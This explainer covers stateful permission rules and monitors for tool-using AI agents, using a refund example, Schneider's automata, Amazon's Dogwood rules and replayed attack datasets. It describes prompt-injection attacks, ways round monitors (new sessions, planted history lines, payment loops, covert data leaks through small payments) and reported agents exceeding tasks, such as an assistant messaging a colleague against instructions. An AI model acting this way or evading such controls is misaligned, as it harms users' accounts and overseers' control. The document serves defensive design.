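# Permission rules for AI agents that depend on earlier tool calls

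## What it means for a permission to depend on earlier tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function, such as one that lists recent bank transactions or sends an email, and a tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments. Some calls move money or delete data and can't be undone, so developers use permission rules to restrict what agents can do. The simplest kind, a stateless rule, depends only on the call the agent is proposing. For example, it might allow emails but not payments. A stateful rule also depends on the agent's history, the ordered record of its tool calls, their arguments and their results. Such a rule might allow a payment only after the agent has looked up who is owed money, or forbid outgoing email once the agent has read a message from a stranger.

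### An assistant with four tools

The model in an agent only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls. At each turn, the harness gives the model its context, which includes the user's request and the history so far. The model responds with the next tool call or ends the task. After running a call, the harness adds the result to the history. The running example is a personal assistant with four tools.

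| Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | none | the user's recent emails |
| list_transactions | a period | payments in and out, with names, amounts and dates |
| send_money | payee, amount | a confirmation |
| send_email | recipient, text | a confirmation |

Anybody can send the user an email, so read_inbox brings untrusted content into the model's context. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or the company operating the agent could have written. An attacker can hide instructions in such text to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate's hidden text tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes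 the weakness to how language models work. A database engine treats commands and data differently, which lets programmers keep injected commands out, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and advises developers to use safeguards that contain no language model to constrain what the system can do.

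Models have become much harder to fool since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. That rate is still high for software with access to a bank account, because attackers can easily send more emails. Agents can also act badly when no one is attacking them. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a web-browsing agent that encountered a "not found" message, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

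A monitor is a safeguard that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each proposed call against a policy, the set of rules for which calls may run. Because the monitor is outside the model, an injection that hijacks the model does not change the monitor's code or rules. Designers can therefore assume the worst case, in which the agent proposes whatever calls an attacker wants, and ask how much damage the policy would still permit.

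### Why a refund defeats a stateless rule

Suppose a user types "refund the person who sent me money last week". Tiffany and colleagues use this request to motivate Sapien, their system in which a language model writes a policy for each task. To carry out the request correctly, the agent first calls list_transactions and finds, say, an incoming payment of $40 from Dana. It then calls send_money with Dana as the payee and $40 as the amount.

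One stateless policy for this task is an allow-list, a fixed list of tools that the agent may use throughout the task with any arguments. The list has to include list_transactions and send_money, so the agent may send any sum to any account, which was the original danger. The list can leave out the two email tools, but leaving out read_inbox doesn't keep strangers' text away from the model if the bank's listing shows the messages that payers attach to payments.

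A stricter rule would also fix the arguments, allowing send_money only to Dana and only for $40. No one could write that rule from the request alone, because the name and amount are in the bank's records, which the agent has not yet read. A general cap of $100 would limit the loss, but a thief could still take $100, and the monitor would refuse a legitimate refund of $150. That refusal would be a false block, which means blocking a call that the user's task legitimately needed.

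A stateful rule avoids this problem by specifying where the values will appear. The agent must first call list_transactions, and may then call send_money only with a payee and an amount that match an incoming payment in the past week's results. Someone can write this rule before the task starts, without knowing that Dana exists. If the agent proposes a payment before the listing, the monitor refuses it. After the listing, the monitor allows a payment of $40 to Dana but refuses $40 to a stranger or $4,000 to Dana.

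The rule is stricter than the allow-list but still doesn't exactly match what the user meant. If three people paid the user last week, it allows a refund to any of them. It also allows a one-cent refund to an attacker who sent the user one cent that week. A hijacked agent could refund Dana ten times unless the rule also limits the number of payments. Tiffany and colleagues concede that generally no policy allows only the appropriate courses of action, because some of what makes an action appropriate is hard to specify exactly.

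Stateless rules can also fail when every value is known in advance, because calls that look harmless individually can together do something the user never asked for. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, describe an office assistant with standing access to a calendar, email and internal messaging. The user asks it to find free meeting slots from the calendar and to contact nobody. The assistant reads the calendar, searches related emails for context, infers a conflict and messages a colleague to reschedule. Each call passes the ordinary permission check, but the sequence exceeds the task. This example supports stateful rules less strongly than the refund example does, since an allow-list containing only the calendar tool would have stopped the assistant at the email search. A rule has to consider earlier calls when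 a task needs two tools and the danger comes from the order in which they are used.

### A policy as a set of permitted histories

A little notation makes the idea exact. Write *h* for the history so far, *c* for the call the agent now proposes, and *h·c* for the history with that call added at the end. A policy is a set *P* of permitted histories, and the monitor applies one test:

allow *c* after *h* if and only if *h·c* is in *P*.

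The set of permitted histories must contain the empty history, or the agent would be in breach before doing anything. It must also be prefix-closed, meaning that if it contains a history, it also contains every shorter history the agent passed through to get there. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains that a program might stop at any moment, so a monitor can't allow an unacceptable history just because later steps could make it acceptable.

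For a single refund, *P* contains the empty history, the history of one call to list_transactions, and every history in which one matching payment follows that call. No history in *P* begins with send_money, so the monitor blocks a payment as the first call.

Stateless policies are the special case in which *P* consists of all sequences of calls from some fixed set of acceptable calls, in any order and of any length. So a stateless policy that permits list_transactions followed by a payment of $40 to Dana must also permit that payment on its own and permit it twice.

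Two kinds of stateful rule are common. An unlock rule allows an action only after some earlier call, as the refund rule does, while a lock rule forbids an action after some earlier call. Both need a session, which is the stretch of activity whose history the monitor can check. If a new session starts with an empty history, earlier locks no longer apply, and the calls that unlock rules require must be made again.

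Current monitors for agents work in much this way. Sapien allows a call only if the history plus that call could begin a sequence the policy permits. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soteria* that a proposed call has no result yet when it is checked. Their monitor therefore adds a provisional entry to the history, with the tool's name, the arguments and a blank for the result, and checks the rules against that. After the tool runs, the monitor fills in the result and rechecks any rule that depends on it. This is harmless for a lookup, but the second check on send_money comes after the money has left, so a rule meant to prevent a bad payment has to rely on information available before the call runs.

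### Schneider's security automaton

A monitor could search the full history before each call, but many policies need far less information. Schneider studied enforcement mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break the policy. These include firewalls and operating-system security kernels. He showed how to specify their policies with what he called security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, including one or more starting states, and a transition table that gives the next state for each kind of step. It rejects any step for which the table has no transition.

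Schneider's first example is a policy for programs that arrive over a network and might leak what they find on the user's machine. Such a program may read files and send messages, but may not send anything after it has read a file. Two states are enough to enforce this policy, one for before the program has read a file and one for after.

| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
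| No file read (start) | move to "File read" | stay | stay |
| File read | stay | no transition: reject | stay |

Replacing FileRead with read_inbox and Send with send_email turns the same table into a lock rule for the assistant. Here are two short sequences of calls.

| Sequence | Proposed call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | send_email | inbox not read | allow | inbox not read |
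| First | list_transactions | inbox not read | allow | inbox not read |
| First | read_inbox | inbox not read | allow | inbox read |
| Second | read_inbox | inbox not read | allow | inbox read |
| Second | list_transactions | inbox read | allow | inbox read |
| Second | send_email | inbox read | refuse | inbox read |

Both sequences consist of the same three calls in opposite orders, so no stateless rule can allow the first and refuse the second. The monitor's state summarizes only what the rule needs from the history, which here is a single bit recording whether the agent has read the inbox.

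The refund rule needs a bigger summary because the monitor has to store the names and amounts from the listing. Schneider's definition allows this because his automata may have infinitely many states. In practice, a programmer writes the state as a few variables. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, gives its automata typed storage slots, called registers, alongside a finite set of states. Its monitor updates the registers only after a tool call has succeeded. A spending limit requires running totals. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works through the rule that an assistant may never transfer more than a set sum to any one recipient in a day. A monitor can apply this rule with one counter for each recipient and day.

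The automaton can block only the actions that its rule counts as sends. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the rule must cover them all. The lock above leaves send_money open after the agent has read the inbox, so a hijacked agent could encode a secret in the amounts of several small payments to the attacker. Schneider's scheme also assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor and that the monitored program cannot write to the automaton's state. For an agent, this means that no tool may bypass the monitor or edit its record.

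### An early lock rule: the Chinese Wall

Rules in which one access blocks another predate Schneider's automata. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a code of practice for market analysts at financial firms, who must not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. The policy sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. For example, a new analyst may open the files of Bank-A, Oil Company-A or Oil Company-B. After opening Oil Company-A's files, the analyst may still open Bank-A's, which belong to a different class, but not Oil Company-B's. An analyst who opened Oil Company-B's files first would instead be barred from Oil Company-A's.

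To apply the rule, the computer keeps a table of which users have accessed which files. Brewer and Nash argue that the Bell-LaPadula model, the leading military model of the day, could not capture the policy correctly because it grants access by comparing fixed attributes of users and files. In their example, an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over one of the sick analyst's clients. Whether that is safe depends on which files the colleague has already opened, which the Bell-LaPadula model does not record.

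Brewer and Nash also found a way around their own basic rule. One analyst, with access to Oil Company-A and Bank-A, copies oil data into the bank's files. A second analyst, who works on Oil Company-B and Bank-A, reads it there. Neither has opened two competitors' files, but the second analyst can now see data from both oil companies. Brewer and Nash added a restriction on writing to prevent this. A lock on an agent has the same weakness if it checks only that agent's own calls and the data can travel through a shared document or a second agent.

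### Stopping a bad action versus bringing about a good one

All the rules so far forbid something. Computer scientists call such requirements safety properties, using "safety" more narrowly than in everyday speech, and contrast them with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the contrast precise. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation. With a liveness property, any finite execution can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

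The refund request contains both a safety property and a liveness property. "Pay nobody except a person who sent money last week" is a safety property, and a payment to anyone else breaks it at a specific call. "The payer gets the money back" is a liveness property. Even after fifty calls without a refund, the fifty-first might be the refund, so a monitor can never conclude at any call that the requirement has been broken. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A monitor can enforce the safety part, but the liveness part depends on the agent.

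Schneider concluded that a mechanism that only observes a program's steps and stops the program can enforce only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) point out that history-based access control, which includes the Chinese Wall, falls within that class. Schneider illustrates the limit with an example from commerce. A monitor can require that once a customer has paid, the seller takes no step except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Likewise, a rule for the assistant could permit only a send_email call to the payee after send_money, but the agent could still end the task without sending the email.

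Schneider's mechanism terminates the offending program, whereas monitors such as Sapien's return the refusal to the agent so that it can try something else. This helps the agent finish its work but doesn't extend what the monitor can guarantee. As Tiffany and colleagues note, an injected instruction to abandon the task produces no forbidden call, so Sapien does not intervene. Soteria's monitor tests requirements such as "a confirmation must follow every write", but only when the task is complete. At that point it can report that a confirmation is missing but can't supply it.

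*More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Such a monitor can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that must immediately allow or block each call cannot enforce it. Once it allows the payment, nothing forces the confirmation, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Holding the payment back can be a problem in practice, because an agent may need the payment's result before it can write the confirmation.

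A deadline can sometimes turn a liveness property into a safety property that a monitor can enforce. For example, "the user eventually gets an answer" becomes "the user gets an answer within ten calls", which the monitor can protect by refusing any further call that would break the limit. Schneider observes that this kind of monitor cannot enforce a deadline in seconds, even though such a deadline is formally a safety property, because stopping the program does not stop the clock.

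Secrecy is also hard to enforce because an email reveals something from the inbox if a different inbox would have changed its text, and that can't be determined from a single history. According to Schneider, mechanisms that claim to block information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that implies it is blocked. The lock on send_email is one of these mechanisms, and because it is so simple, it also refuses a harmless note to the user's dentist. Labels, which are marks such as "private" or "untrusted" that follow data as the agent uses it, are an attempt to make the stricter rule block fewer harmless actions.

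A monitor that refuses every call satisfies all of these safety properties, but the agent can then never pay Dana back. Anyone judging a policy therefore needs to know the attacks it stops, its false blocks, and the agent's task success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly when nobody is attacking it.

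## The record of past calls that the rules read

A monitor can apply a stateful rule only if the history contains the facts that the rule mentions. For the refund rule, the history has to show which payments the bank returned when the agent called list_transactions, and that this call took place in the same session as the proposed payment. A rule with a time limit also needs a clock time for each entry. If one installation serves several people, each entry has to identify the user the agent was acting for, or one user's lookup could allow another user's payment.

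### What ordinary logs leave out

Companies often log what their agents do so that auditors can review it, but an audit log may lack the details a rule needs. For example, the governance records of Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, include the time, the user and the decision, but no argument values or agent output. A monitor reading such a log could establish at most that a payment followed a lookup, not whether the payee appeared in the lookup's result.

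Values are often private, which is a good reason to leave them out. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, Amazon's language for writing stateful rules. Its developers tell operators to decide how long to keep tool-call histories, because these contain sensitive data. An operator who wants the refund rule has to keep a copy of the relevant bank records for as long as the rule might need them.

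Even a complete list of calls and results may not show where a piece of data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a trace, which records what an agent did and read, from provenance, which records how those items depend on one another. If an agent copies a private file and later uploads the copy, the history contains both steps, but a monitor has to work out that the uploaded file holds the private file's contents. *Tether* (2026) points out that Dogwood does not mark files with this information. Whoever writes a Dogwood rule therefore has to list every copying step in advance. This fails if the agent works through a general command line, because the rule cannot extract a file name from an earlier command.

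### Requests, responses and errors in AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a commercial service for running agents. Its gateway is the monitor and also writes the history that stateful rules depend on. Operators write these rules in Dogwood, and a rule can test, for example, whether a certain event happened in the past hour. According to *Authoring temporal policies*, part of Amazon's cloud documentation, one call can produce up to three kinds of event.

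| Event | When the gateway records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| request | when the policy authorizes the call | arguments, caller, gateway, request and session identifiers |
| response | when the tool returns successfully | the same, plus the tool's output |
| error | when the policy denies the call or the tool returns an error | the same as a request, with no output |

In one of Amazon's examples, which closely resembles the refund, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. When the agent calls get_account_balance, the gateway authorizes the call and records a request. The tool returns an account number, and the gateway records a response containing it. When the agent then proposes transfer_funds, the gateway compares the destination with the account number in the earlier response. The rule has to refer to the response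 because it is the only one of these events that contains a tool's output.

The policy must also permit the lookup. If it doesn't, the gateway records the attempted lookup as an error, no response appears, and the agent can never make the transfer. An agent that proposes the transfer too soon after a successful lookup may also be refused, because the gateway records the response shortly after the call completes. AWS advises developers to wait for the response before making a call that depends on it.

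A response shows only that the tool ran without an error. A tool that asks a manager to approve a share sale can run without an error and return "no". The example rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* therefore checks that the output field "approved" is true, and that the stock and number of shares match the proposed sale. A rule can check only the fields that the tool declares. In Amazon's sample banking tools, get_transaction_history declares only a status and an account number as output. No one could write the refund rule against that tool, because it doesn't declare the names and amounts of past payments.

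A rule that checks requests when it should check responses, or the reverse, can be useless or far too strict. The gateway includes the proposed call's own request when it evaluates a rule. Suppose an operator wants a one-minute pause between payments and forbids any payment within a minute of a payment request. Every payment then matches its own request, and the gateway refuses them all. Checking for payment responses instead fixes this, because the proposed payment has no response yet. For a spending cap, counting requests is safer. InfoQ reports that simultaneous transfers can exceed a cap that counts only responses.

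### Who decides where a session begins

AgentCore's gateway considers only events with the same session identifier as the proposed call. The customer's application generates this identifier and sends it with each request, according to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*. If the application omits it while a stateful rule is in force, the request fails. A new identifier starts a session with an empty history, so whoever chooses the identifier can make the gateway ignore all earlier events.

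Such a reset clears any locks and sets spending totals back to zero. AWS warns that a cap on payments within a session is therefore not a security control against a determined caller, who can start another session.

Whether a hijacked agent could do the same depends on how the developer connects it to the gateway. When the user's request enters through the gateway and the agent runs on AgentCore's runtime, the gateway puts the session identifier and the user's identity into a signed token. The platform attaches this token to the agent's later tool calls, so the agent's code never has to handle the identifier, and AWS states that intermediaries cannot alter it. An application that calls the gateway directly has to manage the identifier itself, and its developer should keep it in code that the model cannot influence, because an agent that can open a new session can escape the locks on its old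 one.

The gateway also ties each session to the authenticated caller, so two users who send the same identifier get separate histories. If the operator has not set up authentication, all callers with the same identifier share one history, so one person's payments count toward another's limit.

Developers also have to decide how much activity one identifier should cover. Amazon's documentation compares four choices.

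| New identifier for each | Consequence |
|---|---|
| request | The history is always empty, so stateful rules have nothing to work with. |
| task | Rules cover one job, such as processing an order, and the application must track which calls belong to it. |
| conversation | Limits and locks end with the conversation. Amazon recommends this as a starting point. |
| user | Limits and locks carry over between conversations, including unrelated ones. |

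A session for each conversation works well only if the agent keeps no memory between conversations. An agent that saves notes in long-term memory can read private data on Monday and send it out in a new conversation on Tuesday, when the lock no longer applies. A session for each user would cover both days, but AWS limits each condition to events from the past 24 hours, so a lock lapses a day after the call that triggered it, even if the session is still open.

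A session can also end without anyone intending to remove its locks. If an operator adds or changes a stateful rule, the gateway invalidates all active sessions under that policy, because their histories were recorded under different rules. The application must then start a new session with an empty history, but the model's context may still contain the private message that triggered a lock in the old session. A careful application would clear the context or repeat the lookup that sets the lock.

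A recent change to a common standard leaves more of this work to developers. The Model Context Protocol (2026), through which many agents connect to tools, removed sessions in July. Each request is now self-contained, so any server can handle it without shared storage. For applications that still need state, its maintainers suggest that a tool issue an identifier and the model pass it back as an argument. This is convenient for something like a shopping basket, but it would be a poor way to define a session for security rules, because a hijacked agent could leave the identifier out or ask for a new one.

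### Replaying recorded attacks through a monitor

Researchers can test stateful rules on recordings of earlier runs, without running an agent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with three public collections. AgentDojo contains runs in which agents handle banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, some of them with injected instructions. STAC contains 483 attacks that build up to a harmful action through calls that look harmless. R-Judge contains 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

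The researchers converted each recording into a list of events and fed it to MonPoly, an existing program that checks events against rules in metric first-order temporal logic. A temporal logic can refer to earlier events. "First-order" means that a rule can compare values such as payees, and "metric" means that it can limit how long ago an event happened. The researchers wrote five generic rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

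- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a configuration

The rule for money, for instance, is

financial(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*),

where ◆ means "at some earlier point in the run". A script assigned tools to these categories by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names.

The main AgentDojo test used recorded runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with no defence in place. Attackers had succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, and at least one rule fired in 1,354 of those successes (70.1 percent). The rules also fired in 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3 percent). Kekatos and colleagues consider that rate too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the generic rules only to select runs for human review.

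These totals conceal large differences between kinds of work. The table also includes two narrower rules.

| Rules applied | AgentDojo runs | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five generic rules | all | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Five generic rules | banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Five generic rules | Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Five generic rules | office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
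| Five generic rules | travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Generic money rule alone | banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Known payee required | banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Generic sending rule alone | office work | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Known recipient required | office work | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, both attackers and ordinary users want the agent to move money, so a rule that flags nearly every payment flags legitimate requests as well as attacks. Across the 22 models with undefended recordings, the generic rules flagged between 48.4 and 91.7 percent of successful attacks and between 16.7 and 34.8 percent of benign runs.

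On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 attacks (71.8 percent), and two other monitoring programs gave the same count. The rules did worse on R-Judge, where they flagged 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. This is largely because the unsafe records often involve bad advice, misinformation or leaked private details, and a rule about the order of calls cannot judge the meaning of a text.

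A flag also has to come early enough to help. In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7 percent it fired at that call. A live monitor could have refused the call in either case. But the recordings can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or how many benign tasks would have failed. A flag on a benign run indicates a possible false block, but the agent might still have finished the task another way.

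The test also shows that detection depends heavily on recording tools under unambiguous names. An early version of the script treated any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, to catch words like "acknowledge". "Slack" also contains "ack", so adding someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in that run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack runs from 40.3 to 63.9 percent. The researchers then tried three other ways of sorting tools into categories. Detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0 to 79.9 percent, and the share of benign runs flagged ranged from 26.0 to 43.9 percent.

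### What a known payee adds

The generic rules refer to earlier approvals, but AgentDojo's recordings contain none, so the rules fired whenever the agent used a risky kind of tool. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The 70.1 percent figure therefore measures what a stateless rule can do, even though the rules' language can refer to history.

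The known-payee rule does depend on the history. It fires on a transfer to payee *p* unless *p* appeared earlier as the sender or recipient in account data:

transfer(*p*) → ◆ known_payee(*p*).

In one example, an agent makes the same calls in two banking runs. It reads the inbox, retrieves past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice and the transactions include the supplier's account. In the attacked run, the attacker's account number appears only in the text of an email. The known-payee rule allows the first transfer and flags the second.

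This reduced the share of benign banking runs flagged from 44.0 to 24.0 percent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. The benign figures come from only 25 runs, of which 6 were flagged instead of 11. Results from other models make the reduction more convincing. Across 700 benign banking runs from all the models, the known-payee rule removed 75 flags, so the benefit wasn't limited to GPT-4o. The rule could not add any flags because it fires only where the generic money rule already does.

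### Why approvals and times were missing

Even with better logging, AgentDojo's runs would contain no approvals, because the user sends only one message, stating the task at the start, and an approval can only follow a proposal from the agent. STAC's runs include more user messages, but only 3 of its 483 attacks contain words of permission before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues found that users gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail tasks in which the agent must ask the user before changing anything. However, τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so they couldn't use it to measure detection.

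None of the three attack collections records clock times either. The researchers therefore wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits, such as one that allows an export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. This shows that MonPoly can apply such rules, but not how many real attacks they would catch.

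Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event include twelve fields to make better tests possible. The table shows each field for the $40 refund to Dana.

| Field | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| timestamp | the date and time of the payment |
| actor | the assistant, acting for its user |
| tool | send_money |
| action | a payment |
| object | $40 from the user's account |
| recipient | Dana |
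| source | the list_transactions result that contained Dana's payment |
| approval_id | the user's confirmation, if there was one |
| session_id | the conversation in which the user asked for the refund |
| state_before | the balance before the payment |
| state_after | the balance after the payment |
| trust_domain | the bank's records, as opposed to a stranger's text |

The existing collections record the tool and the action and, in some runs, the object and recipient. They lack timestamps, approvals, sessions, states and trust domains. The researchers argue that adding these would take little effort, because the harness has all this information when the agent calls a tool. AgentCore's events already include the caller, the tool, its arguments and the session, and its gateway timestamps them, but AgentCore's published event format has no general field for a trust domain or for the state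 before and after a call.

### Keeping false entries out of the history

Kekatos and colleagues tested whether untrusted content in the history could defeat their known-payee rule. Their original check searched earlier text for payees without verifying who had supplied it. When the researchers planted a suitable line naming the attacker, the check accepted the attacker as known in 94 percent of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar check on email recipients failed in 99 percent of the flagged office runs. The attacker doesn't need to fool the model at this point, because the planted text defeats the monitor directly.

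The researchers then changed the check to count a payee as known only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup that the agent had issued. None of the planted lines worked against this version. On the original recordings, both versions flagged 403 of 576 successful banking attacks and the same 6 of 25 benign runs, so a test without tampered histories would not have revealed that the first version was unsafe.

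This result covers only the planted lines the researchers tried. They note that the check would fail if an attacker could forge a matching lookup or take control of the tool that answers it. The one-cent trick still works, and it does more damage here than under the refund rule because the known-payee rule sets no limit on the amount. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, such as requiring confirmation for new payees and tying each approval to an exact payee and amount. They could not test these conditions because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

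Amazon's rule for transfers to a looked-up account has the same protection. It matches an output field in a response that the gateway recorded from a named tool, so an account number in an email would not satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues, whose office assistant exceeded its task by messaging a colleague, apply this principle to every field their monitor uses. The monitor takes the user's identity from the authenticated session, the tool from the call it intercepts, and the type of action from the tool's registered description. It ignores the agent's justification for a call. Before a later call may rely on a tool's output, the monitor checks the claimed output against what the tool returned and which resources it used. If the monitor can't establish a required field, it refuses the call.

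The researchers tested their monitor on 1,248 workflows they had constructed. It missed none of the 1,008 that it should have blocked, while the strongest alternative, which combined fixed rules with a history, missed 509. They built the test around the kinds of violation their monitor targets, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. On plans that a language model wrote without knowing the rules, the monitor blocked 92.8 percent of the violations, compared with 68.8 percent for the strongest alternative. A drawback of the stricter record is that the prototype refuses any call that draws on the results of more than one earlier step.

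All these checks depend on no one being able to edit the record. According to the documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, an agent treats its message history as trusted input, so a developer who loads that history from a source outside the application's control may give the agent fabricated tool results. The documentation recommends building the history within the application and saving it only where the application alone can write. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's developers likewise tell operators to authenticate events, use trusted timestamps and keep each customer's history separate. Tamper-evident records, in which any later change can be detected, would give stronger protection, but Wang and colleagues found little reporting of them in the 71 works they reviewed.

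## Rules that unlock an action after another call

Operators of AgentCore write unlock rules in Dogwood, which Amazon released as open source in August 2026. Dogwood builds on Cedar, Amazon's earlier language for stateless rules, and every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. According to InfoQ, Amazon made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's tools for proving facts about a policy can't handle conditions on earlier tool calls.

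### Permits, forbids and two operators

Every Dogwood rule is either a permit or a forbid. It names a principal (who is asking), an action (which tool) and a resource (in AgentCore, the gateway that receives the call). The monitor allows a call only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does.

A rule can also have conditions. An ordinary condition depends only on the proposed call, while a condition marked "temporal" can also depend on earlier events in the session. Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the temporal condition first and adds the result to the request as one more fact. Cedar then evaluates the request as it would any single request.

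Unlock rules mostly use two temporal operators. "Formerly within" is true if a matching event happened within a given time before the proposed call. For events numbered in order, with event *i* at time *tᵢ*, the logical form is

◆[*w*] ψ holds at event *i* if and only if some event *j* ≤ *i* satisfies ψ and *tᵢ* − *tⱼ* ≤ *w*.

"Since within" suits a permission that a later event should cancel. It is true if a starting event happened within the given time and a second condition has held at every event after it:

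φ S[*w*] ψ holds at event *i* if and only if some event *j* ≤ *i* satisfies ψ, *tᵢ* − *tⱼ* ≤ *w*, and every event *k* with *j* < *k* ≤ *i* satisfies φ.

For example, φ could be "this event is not a completed payment" and ψ could be "a manager approved a payment". The formula is then true if a manager approved a payment recently and no payment has completed since. AgentCore requires a time window *w* in every such condition, so a rule can't check whether something has ever happened.

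### The refund rule in five steps

The refund to Dana needs a permit for send_money with a temporal condition. To keep the rule short, suppose list_transactions returns a single incoming payment with a payer field and an amount field. A separate permit lets the agent call list_transactions at any time. We can build the condition on send_money in five steps, each of which fixes one error.

| Step | Condition for paying amount *a* to payee *p* | Error it closes |
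|---|---|---|
| 1 | ◆[24 h] lookup requested | paying without looking anything up |
| 2 | ◆[24 h] lookup returned | paying after a failed lookup |
| 3 | ◆[5 min] lookup returned | relying on an old result |
| 4 | ◆[5 min] lookup returned (*p*, *a*) | paying the wrong person or amount |
| 5 | (no completed payment) S[5 min] lookup returned (*p*, *a*) | paying twice on one lookup |

The next table shows the verdict on the last payment in each sequence. All payments are for $40, and the calls follow one another within five minutes unless the table gives a longer wait.

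| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay Dana | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| lookup fails, pay Dana | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| lookup succeeds, two hours pass, pay Dana | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| lookup succeeds, pay a stranger | allow | allow | allow | refuse | refuse |
| lookup succeeds, pay Dana, pay Dana again | allow | allow | allow | allow | refuse |
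| lookup succeeds, pay Dana | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| lookup succeeds, pay Dana, look up again, pay Dana again | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |

Steps 1 and 2 differ by one word in Dogwood, because step 1 matches a request event and step 2 matches a response event. If the bank's server is down, the history still contains the agent's request, so under step 1 the agent could pay a name it had guessed.

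Step 3 matters because the facts can change. In two hours, Dana's bank might reverse the original payment, or the user might refund Dana by hand. A short window also means the agent has to repeat the lookup if the user takes six minutes to answer a question, but this is a minor drawback when the lookup is quick and free.

The first three steps catch careless agents but don't stop a hijacked one, which can call list_transactions and then pay the attacker. Step 4 constrains a hijacked agent because the bank determines what the lookup returns. *VIGIL* (2026) presents a language for checking recorded agent behaviour. Its rules do this matching with variables, which tie two steps to the same value so that a check on one item doesn't count as a check on another.

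With step 5 added, the complete rule looks like this in Dogwood, with tool names shortened:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when temporal {
    !Action::"send_money"::response{ eventResource: resource }
    since within 5m
    Action::"list_transactions"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.payer:  context.input.payee,
        output.amount: context.input.amount
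    }
};
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and "context.input" refers to the arguments of the proposed call. AgentCore requires the "eventResource" line, which limits the match to events at the same gateway.

Under the rule as written, any completed payment cancels the permission, even one to somebody else. If the agent looks up Dana and Erik before paying either, refunding Dana also cancels the permission to refund Erik, so the agent has to look Erik up again. Adding the payee to the first pattern would fix this, so that only a payment to Erik cancels the permission to refund Erik.

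### What single use leaves open

A more serious gap, shown in the last row of the verdict table, is that the agent can renew its own permission by repeating the lookup. AWS's example of single use, where a balance lookup stands in for an approval, also allows a new transfer after each new lookup. A single-use rule stops an agent from accidentally sending the same payment twice in a row, but a hijacked agent can alternate lookups and payments until the account is empty. Preventing that requires either a lock on repeated payments or an unlocking event that the agent can't produce by itself.

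The permission ends only when the gateway records the payment's response, so two payments sent in quick succession can both pass if the bank is slow to reply. The agent might also pay twice if the bank sends the money but its reply gets lost. Matching requests instead of responses would not help, because each payment's own request would then block it.

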